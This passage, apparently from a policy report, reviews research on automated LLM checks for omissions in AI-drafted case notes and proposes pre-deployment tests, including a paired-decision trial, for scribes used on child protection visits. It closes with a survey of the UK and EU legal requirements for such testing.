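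Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each word in its input to the others. A deleted line leaves no words to relate to. When they put a marker wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also showed how many gaps there were and where. To add such markers to a case note, someone would already have to know what it lacked.

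The results in *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* are from early 2025 models, and the benchmark's website still lists the same models as leaders. Current models might do far better. An ordinary file-comparison program would find every gap in the benchmark, since each copy otherwise matches the original line by line. It wouldn't help with a note of a home visit, which rewords the whole conversation. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is worrying for case records because a note that omits only a bruise has a single gap.

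### One question per fact

Fox and colleagues succeeded by replacing "Is anything missing?" with a series of narrower questions, such as "Does the note say that the baby has a bruise?" They did this in two ways.

The first was a pipeline in which one model listed the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second model removed weak or repeated facts, leaving about 38, and graded those for severity. The judge then decided whether each fact was in the note, and the pipeline flagged the note if any critical fact was missing.

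The other was a single long prompt that GEPA had written during an earlier search. It tells the judge to list the transcript's facts and look for each one in the note. The researchers first ran every judge with no reasoning and a limit of 1,024 tokens, which was too little space to follow the instruction, so the prompt seemed useless. With reasoning turned up and a 12,000-token limit, the judge gave most intact notes 10 out of 10. The researchers then flagged any note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs.

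| | Pipeline | Single long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% (72 of 293) | 36.9% (108 of 293) |
| Intact notes flagged | 2.7% (3 of 112) | 6.2% (7 of 112) |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Reported cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact, its severity and a quotation | A score below 10 |

The long prompt finds more, but the pipeline's flags are easier to act on. A reviewer can fix the note in seconds when told that it omits an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, but has to reread the transcript when given only a score of 9.

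Neither method makes it safe to assume that an unflagged note is complete. Suppose a council checks 1,000 notes, 200 of which have an omission like those in the test. The pipeline would flag about 49 of the 200 and 22 of the other 800. Of the 929 notes it passed, 151 (16%) would still have an omission, compared with 20% of all notes before any check. With the long prompt, 14% of the passed notes would still have one.

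The pipeline's simple rule caught more omissions than the usual approach of averaging the verdicts into a coverage score. One missing fact in 38 barely changes an average, so intact notes averaged 95.3% and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%. On a smaller set of notes kept back for testing, the rule found 20.6% of the omissions, while a threshold on the average found 7.6% with the same rate of false alarms.

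Giving the judge the list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised its paired score on omissions from 0.570 to 0.634. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.786. So the list accounts for roughly a third of the improvement, and the separate verdicts for the rest.

The pipeline may have an unfair advantage, since the benchmark's pairs were also built by listing facts from transcripts. The best evidence against this is that a cruder recipe, with its own prompts and its own list of about 62 facts, reached 0.801 on the same pairs. That recipe ranked the pairs well but was useless as a tool, because it flagged 98.7% of intact notes, almost none of which contained every listed fact. Sebastian Fox, the lead author and a physician, also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and an ordinary judge disagreed. He didn't know which verdict was whose and sided with the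 pipeline each time, though an outside clinician's review would have been stronger evidence.

Newer models may depend less on an elaborate pipeline. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, an ordinary prompt asking for one score flagged 19.9% of notes with an omission and 2.1% of intact ones. None of the eight GPT designs came close to this. Gemini still did better on added content than on missing content, with paired scores of 0.96 and 0.68. On the notes kept back for testing, using Gemini inside the pipeline raised detection only from 16.5% to 22.1%. Gemini's reasoning cannot be switched off, so some of its advantage may come from reasoning for longer. Extra reasoning also helped the GPT judge with missing content, but it improved its scores on added content too, so the gap didn't close.

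### A fact that survives under another heading

The benchmark has 57 cases in which the main statement of a fact is missing but a full restatement remains elsewhere in the note. The pipeline flagged none of them, and the long prompt flagged four.

A note of the invented home visit might have a blank injuries section but include "ask the health visitor about the bruise on his cheek" in the plan. A judge asked whether the note mentions the bruise will correctly answer yes. Someone who reads the whole note will also find the bruise, so it is reasonable to argue that the checker should not flag an omission.

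People and software often go straight to one section. In 55 of the 61 restatement cases that the researchers built, the surviving mention was under a different heading. A colleague who compiles a chronology of injuries from the injuries section of each note will miss the bruise. Fox and colleagues suggest checking coverage section by section, but they have not tested this.

### Disagreement about what is critical

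The pipeline's rule depends on somebody grading each fact, which models do inconsistently without a written rubric. The two models whose kappa was only 0.177 gave the same grade to 66% of 171 details, which sounds respectable until kappa corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. These figures imply a $p_e$ of about 59%, so the two models agreed only slightly more often than if each had assigned its usual mix of grades at random. One model graded more harshly, rating as critical 37 of 52 details that the other rated as supporting.

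Graders using the written rubric consider first whether the next clinician would act differently if the error went uncorrected, then whether the error removes a safety net, and then whether it weakens the record. The kappa of 0.662 with the rubric came from other models and details. With the original, harder method of matching details, kappa was still between 0.50 and 0.56, so the rubric probably accounts for most of the improvement. A clinician from outside the team used the rubric to grade 12 scribe errors without seeing the existing grades, and gave the same grade for nine and a grade one level away for the other three.

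A rubric makes graders consistent, but it can also lead them all to grade severely. When Fox regraded ten of the facts that had triggered the pipeline, he rated one critical on a quick reading and six after looking at more context, though all ten still seemed to him to matter. In child protection, it is easy to say what the next person would do about the bruise, because Surrey's procedure specifies the action, but harder to say for the partner's return, which might or might not prompt a visit.

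### The reading that remains

An automated check can find most omissions if reviewers are willing to read many flagged passages. Bedi and colleagues used one detector for unsupported sentences and another for omissions, and limited how many errors each could miss. The first caught 83% to 95% of unsupported sentences by flagging 8% to 24% of each summary. The second caught 89% to 92% of omissions, but it had to show reviewers 26% to 72% of the source.

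For long discharge records, that meant about 236 of 359 sentences, which is close to rereading the whole file. Part of the burden comes from a demanding standard for what a summary should include. GPT-5, which labelled the errors, counted 61% of the sentences in those records as omissions. Its labels agreed with a clinician's nearly as well as a second clinician's did, so the standard is not unusual, but no short summary could meet it.

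A check based on the transcript also would not reveal a question that the worker never asked. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026) studied the same kind of gap in chatbots that answer people with mental health problems. The paper counts a reply as having an omission if it leaves out advice that the person needed, such as a crisis line for someone who mentions self-harm. LLM judges were right only about 52% of the time on that material, and classifiers that used features designed with experts reached an F1 of 0.59 to 0.64 for omissions. These figures don't carry over to case notes, where an omission is a fact that the source establishes but the note leaves out.

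### From test notes to working records

Each note in the benchmark has one planted gap, but real notes have more. When Fox and colleagues ran their methods on 261 notes from the commercial scribes in their census, the pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of those in which the census had found no error. The long prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of these false alarms were probably real omissions that the census had missed. After the researchers reset the long prompt's threshold, it flagged 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission and 5.2% of those with no known error. An agency would have to set such a threshold using its own notes, after people had checked a sample by hand.

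The pipeline flagged 45 of the flawed notes, and in 34 of them (about three-quarters) it seemed to identify the same fact that the census had found missing. The researchers matched the wording by computer, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that the method finds real omissions as well as planted ones.

All the evidence for these two methods comes from English-language medical consultations that used actors, simulated patients or scripts the team wrote. Most results depend on one GPT model. Physicians' labels confirm that the judges can spot altered statements, but no comparable outside labels exist for omissions. The researchers sell evaluation tools and recommend a pipeline they designed, but they have published the pairs, the prompts and the judgments.

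Nobody appears to have tried either method on social work records. Home visits last longer than most consultations, and each extra fact is another chance for a false alarm. If a visit had four times as many facts as a consultation, and each fact carried the same risk, the pipeline would wrongly flag about 10% of intact notes, up from 2.7%.

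## Which evaluations would catch consequential errors before deployment

Before a council uses an AI scribe on child protection visits, it needs to know how often the drafts omit or distort something important, how many of those errors its own staff correct, and whether the remaining errors would lead a colleague to a different decision. It can't rely on automated checks that nobody has tried on social work records. No single test covers all three questions, but six are worth considering, and several take little extra work once someone has listed the facts in each test case.

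### Six tests and the errors they find

| Test | Omission | Softening | Hardening | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact list made from the source | Yes | If the list keeps the speaker's words | If the list records the speaker's doubt | No, unless someone also checks the draft against the source |
| Planted errors | Share that reviewers catch | Share that reviewers catch | Share that reviewers catch | Share that reviewers catch |
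| Swap test | If one group suffers more | If one group suffers more | If one group suffers more | If one group suffers more |
| Repeated drafting | If some drafts keep the fact | If the wording varies | If the wording varies | If only some drafts contain it |
| Re-summarising a draft | Facts lost on reuse | Wording softened on reuse | Doubts lost on reuse | Whether it spreads, and any new ones |
| Paired decisions | If it changes a decision | If it changes a decision | If it changes a decision | If it changes a decision |

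To make a fact list, someone reads the transcript of a test visit without seeing the draft, writes down each fact and grades its severity against written criteria. A second person then checks whether each fact appears in the draft. A language model can write the first version of the list, but the result may be a stricter standard than most people would set. The models Fox and colleagues used kept an average of 25 to 33 core facts per consultation, compared with 24 in lists written by people.

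Each entry in the list has to keep the speaker's words and any doubt they expressed, so that softened or hardened wording can be caught. For the invented home visit, an entry might read "small bruise, left cheek; mother doesn't know the cause, wonders about the cot bars". The list contains only what people said aloud. The main requirement is staff time. The transcript of an hour's visit takes about 40 minutes to read, and listing, grading and checking might bring the total to two hours. A hundred visits would take one person five or six weeks.

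Planted-error tests measure how well reviewers catch the tool's errors, rather than the tool itself. They are worth running because doctors in Biro's study missed most of the planted errors. Testers should use simulated visits, because reviewers need their own memory of the conversation and an error planted in a live file could harm a child. Deleting one sentence is often not enough to create an omission, because the same fact may appear elsewhere. In the complete notes that Fox and colleagues built, just over half of the critical facts that a scribe could plausibly get wrong appeared more than once. Some drafts should contain no planted error, so that reviewers don't learn to expect one. Reviewers will still be more alert than usual, so the result is a best case for how many errors they would catch in normal work.

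The test doesn't show how often the tool makes errors, but the two results combine:

$$\text{faulty notes filed} = \text{faulty drafts} \times (1 - \text{share that reviewers correct})$$

If 4% of drafts omit a critical fact and reviewers restore a third of those facts, about 2.7% of filed notes will still omit one.

Swap tests are quick to run, since software can change the sex of the person in hundreds of transcripts overnight. Rickman's study showed that they can reveal a consistent difference between groups, but they need a paraphrase baseline and miss any error that the tool makes for everybody. They also leave the speech recogniser untested, because they change only the text. Testing whether a tool works as well for a father with a strong accent requires actors to read the same script aloud in different accents.

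Repeated drafting means giving the tool the same transcript several times. If it omits the bruise in 20% of drafts, one draft has a 20% chance of revealing the problem, while ten drafts have a $1-0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$ chance. The direct evidence is old and comes from ChatGPT-4, whose repeated drafts of the same medical note varied a good deal. The extra drafts cost almost nothing, and checkers can reuse the fact list. An error the tool makes every time won't show up as variation, so checkers should compare each draft with the list and not only with the other drafts.

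In a re-summarising test, the council runs the draft through whatever its staff will use next, such as a tool that writes chronologies, and checks the final document against the original fact list, because checking it against the draft would miss anything the draft had already lost. Small losses compound, so if each of three steps keeps a critical fact 97% of the time, it survives all three about 91% of the time. Studies of repeated rewording and of invented diagnoses in hospital records both suggest that errors accumulate or spread, but neither used social work files. The test also leaves out any corrections people would make between steps.

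A paired-decision test compares decisions made from the draft with decisions made on the same cases from the full source. It comes closest to measuring consequential errors directly but is by far the most expensive of the six evaluations. It can miss a serious error when a reader reaches the right decision for another reason. There appears to be no published test of this kind for AI-drafted social work records. The study of heart-failure summaries came close, but it didn't collect decisions.

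### A proposed paired-decision test for child protection

Nobody has run this proposed design. A service could change any of its numbers before starting, but not afterwards.

Twenty councils run the test together, because few could afford it alone. They write scripts for 800 simulated home visits, based on closed cases with the identifying details changed, and hire actors to play the families. In 400 scripts, somebody mentions a fact that requires same-day action under a written procedure, such as an unexplained bruise on a baby who can't yet crawl. The fact should come up naturally, halfway through a story about something else. The other 400 scripts contain worries, but none that require same-day action.

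Two social workers make each visit together. A coin toss decides which of them uses the scribe and which takes notes as usual, and neither sees the other's note. Without the ordinary notes, the councils could not tell whether the scribe caused a missed case or the case would have been missed anyway. Both workers return to their normal caseloads and file by the end of the next day, so the worker using the scribe has no more time to review the draft than she would in practice.

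Three experienced practitioners watch a recording of each visit, without seeing the notes, and decide by majority what should happen next. Their verdict serves as the decision based on the full source and also determines which visits count as urgent.

Eighty duty social workers who took no part in the visits then read 20 notes each, ten produced with an AI scribe and ten without, and never two about the same visit. For each note they choose between no further action, a planned follow-up, a full assessment and same-day action. All the notes use one template, and nobody tells the readers which came from a scribe. Readers may still recognise some by their style, so at the end they guess each note's origin, and the councils publish how often the guesses were right. The statistician knows the two kinds only as A and B until the analysis is complete.

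The main outcome is the share of urgent visits for which a reader chooses anything less than same-day action. Of $n$ urgent visits, let $b$ be the number missed only from the scribe's note and $c$ the number missed only from the ordinary note. The difference between the two miss rates, and its standard error, are

$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

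Before the first visit, the councils publish a rule. They will refuse to launch the scribe if any of these is true:

1. The upper confidence limit, $d + 1.645\,\mathrm{SE}$, is above 5 percentage points.
2. Readers of the scribe's notes miss more than 10% of urgent visits.
3. The same upper limit, calculated for *unnecessary* same-day action on the other visits, is above 5 points.

The first condition requires the tool's supporters to show that it is safe enough. Suppose readers miss 36 urgent visits with the scribe's notes that they catch with the ordinary ones, and miss 24 with the ordinary notes that they catch with the scribe's. The 3-point difference could be chance, but its upper limit is 6.2 points, so the councils refuse the tool. With 31 and 29, the upper limit is 3.7 points and the tool meets the condition. The second condition prevents a bad scribe from passing just because the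 ordinary notes are bad too. The third covers hardened wording and fabrications that make a safe family look dangerous.

The number of visits follows from the 5-point margin. If 15% of urgent visits get the right decision from one note and the wrong one from the other, and the scribe is really as good as ordinary practice, an 80% chance of meeting the first condition requires

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2 \times 0.15}{0.05^2} \approx 371$$

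urgent visits. A margin of 10 points would need only about 93, but it could allow a scribe that causes one extra missed case in every ten urgent ones. A margin of 2 points would need over 2,300.

If each visit lasts half an hour and each note takes another half-hour, the visits and notes take 1,600 hours of staff time. The panel needs 1,200 hours, and the readers need about 270, at ten minutes a note. The total is roughly 150 hours per council, plus the actors' fees.

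Because both workers share one conversation, the design can't show whether a scribe changes the questions people ask, as it may have done in Swindon, where assessments got shorter. It also can't measure rare errors.

### What a clean sample proves

A clean result on 140 cases would have left room for a 2.1% error rate in the DBS tool. The same reasoning works for any number of drafts. If checkers find no serious error in $n$ drafts, the true rate $p$ could still be as high as the value at which a clean result would happen 5% of the time:

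$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 drafts, this is about 1%. In a hypothetical service that produces one draft for each of its 1,200 cases a month, 1% would be 12 serious errors a month.

| Drafts checked, no serious error found | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) | Errors a month in 1,200 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | Up to 70 |
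| 300 | 1.0% | Up to 12 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Up to 4 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 1 |

The true rate may be far lower, even zero. But a tool that makes a serious error in 0.5% of drafts, or six a month in this service, has a 22% chance of producing 300 drafts without one. If the checkers find one serious error in the 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, or 19 a month.

The calculation assumes that checkers notice every error. If they find only half, as the clinicians in Bedi's study did with omissions, the error rate could still be 2% even when they find no errors in a sample of 300.

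It also assumes that the drafts come from different cases. Ten drafts of each of 30 visits make 300 drafts, but a visit that confuses the tool once is likely to confuse it again. With $m$ drafts per visit and a correlation of $\rho$ between drafts of the same visit, the sample is worth roughly

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent drafts. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 300 drafts are worth about 55, and the upper limit is over 5%.

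The choice of test cases matters at least as much as their number. Suppose one visit in ten includes a critical fact. A test of 300 ordinary drafts then gives the tool only about 30 chances to omit one. Even if it omits none, its omission rate could be as high as 9.5%, or about 11 of the 120 such visits the service makes each month. If all 300 test visits include a critical fact and the tool omits none, the limit falls to 1%, or about one visit a month. The same amount of checking is ten times as informative about omissions, provided that the test visits resemble real ones. Choosing visits this way doesn't improve the test for fabrications, because a tool can invent something about any family.

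### Objections to testing first

Practitioners disagree about which errors are serious. Written criteria, such as Fox and colleagues' rubric, reduce this disagreement but don't end it. The proposed test avoids most of it by counting only facts for which a written procedure already requires action. It therefore misses harms that build up slowly, such as neglect, where no single fact meets the threshold for action. A council could report errors about these harms separately, but it would struggle to write a launch rule for them that everyone accepted.

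The design uses actors because real cases are confidential. But invented scripts may be too tidy and understate the errors, as the team's own scenarios may have done in the census of medical scribes. So a council should also check a small sample of real visits, with the families' agreement and on its own systems, before the supplier deletes the audio. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets organisations in the EU process sensitive data to test for bias where strictly necessary, if synthetic or anonymised data won't do, and requires them to delete it afterwards.

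Suppliers can change a tool after it passes. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of the three commercial scribes they tested, so they could only record the dates of the notes. A council has more leverage as a buyer, and its contract can require version numbers, notice of changes and the right to stay on the old version until a retest is complete. The council can keep 100 test recordings with their fact lists, hide them from the supplier so that nobody tunes the tool to them, and rerun them after each change. Repeating the whole paired-decision test every few months is unrealistic, so the councils would have to decide in advance which changes are big enough to justify it, and they will sometimes guess wrong.

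The objection is right that delay has drawbacks. Staff wait longer for the time savings, and ordinary notes omit important facts too. Suppose ordinary notes omit the critical fact in 5% of the service's 120 such visits a month, and a scribe would omit it in 3%. Each month of testing would then lose two or three facts that the scribe would have kept. If the rates are reversed, each month of testing saves as many. Nobody will know which rate is lower until someone compares them. Councils can limit the drawbacks by setting an end date for the test and meanwhile using the scribe for staff supervision and routine meetings, where an omission is less likely to endanger a child.

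### What British law requires

No UK law appears to require councils to measure omissions before using a scribe. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) calls the law on AI "patchy and confused" and asks for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. The committee also found that technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. The duty to make adequate inquiries, which lawyers raised over the Home Office's asylum tools, seems to apply to councils too, but it doesn't specify how many drafts they should check.

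Central government departments must publish transparency records, like the one for the DBS tool, for certain tools. The UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) only encourages other public bodies to do so. The Local Government Lawyer article reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute wants the government to make records compulsory for councils' transcription tools. That would help outsiders find out which tools councils use, but it would not amount to a test, since most teams need only three to five hours to write a record and can publish it when the pilot starts.

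*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for public bodies that build or buy AI, covers accuracy, fairness and testing before deployment. The UK Government's *Guidance for developing data analytics tools* (2024) has a chapter on testing and evaluation in children's social care, but it is written for councils that analyse data, not those that draft notes with a language model. The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence AI in case recording* covers records in children's social care, with a section on policy gaps and a list of resources for responsible deployment. Neither these documents nor the Department for Education's national guidance of November 2026 appears to set a standard test or a maximum error rate for AI-drafted social care records.

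Health services have firmer rules. Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, a law firm's guide, explains that suppliers must verify the safety of any digital product for NHS use, whether or not it counts as a medical device. The NHS organisation must separately produce a safety case, a hazard log and a plan for monitoring the hazards. On 29 July 2026 the medicines regulator added guidance on which scribes are medical devices, according to NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). But a common way to measure errors has been slow to arrive. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* promised a consistent approach to evaluation, and a later NHS England page scheduled guidance on evaluation and monitoring for 2026 and 2027. That guidance is meant for "health and care settings", so adult social care might eventually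 be able to adapt parts of it.

### Preparatory tasks and postponed duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act comes much closer to requiring the kind of test proposed here. It requires high-risk systems to be tested before launch against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page. A rule such as "refuse if the upper limit is above 5 points" would fit that wording well. The high-risk list includes some systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to help examine asylum claims.

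Many drafting tools may be exempt from the duty, however, because the Act exempts a listed system that only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) exempts a tool that transcribes and summarises a conversation with someone applying for public assistance, if the case handler was present and can check the summary, so that the summary supports the decision without being decisive. Yet experiments on review suggest that the ability to check a draft is a weak safeguard. The guidelines also state that a provider can't exempt a system simply by requiring human involvement, and that the exemptions should be read narrowly.

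For asylum, the European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* page exempts tools that produce "neutral summaries" of interviews. A tool loses the exemption if it adds elements that the applicant's statements don't contain, assesses credibility or links the statements to the law. The first condition covers fabrication, but the page has no matching condition for omission, such as a summary that leaves out a second arrest. The Commission is stricter about documents, since a tool that files visa papers can be exempt only if it does not rank, filter out or hide any of them. One could argue that a summarisation tool should also lose its exemption if it omits a material fact, because every summary filters facts.

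Johari, a law lecturer writing for the Refugee Law Initiative, treats generative tools in asylum decisions as high-risk because they rewrite testimony instead of retrieving it. On that view, postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems leaves applicants exposed to errors they can't see. Examples in the European Commission's guidelines suggest that such tools are not high-risk, but the Commission describes the guidelines as non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Until it does, each provider assesses its own system, supervised by national authorities.

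Child protection is harder to classify. The guidelines' examples of essential benefits and services include unemployment support, social housing and home care, but not inquiries into whether a child is safe. A scribe might therefore fall outside the high-risk list. But if its notes feed a system that ranks families for home care, and their joint output materially influences who gets it, the guidelines treat the combination as one high-risk system.

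These testing duties do not apply yet. The 2026 regulation postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list. A system already in use by then will be covered only if its design changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. An authority that adopts a high-risk summarisation tool in 2026 and does not significantly change its design could therefore use it for more than three years before the Act requires anyone to have tested it.
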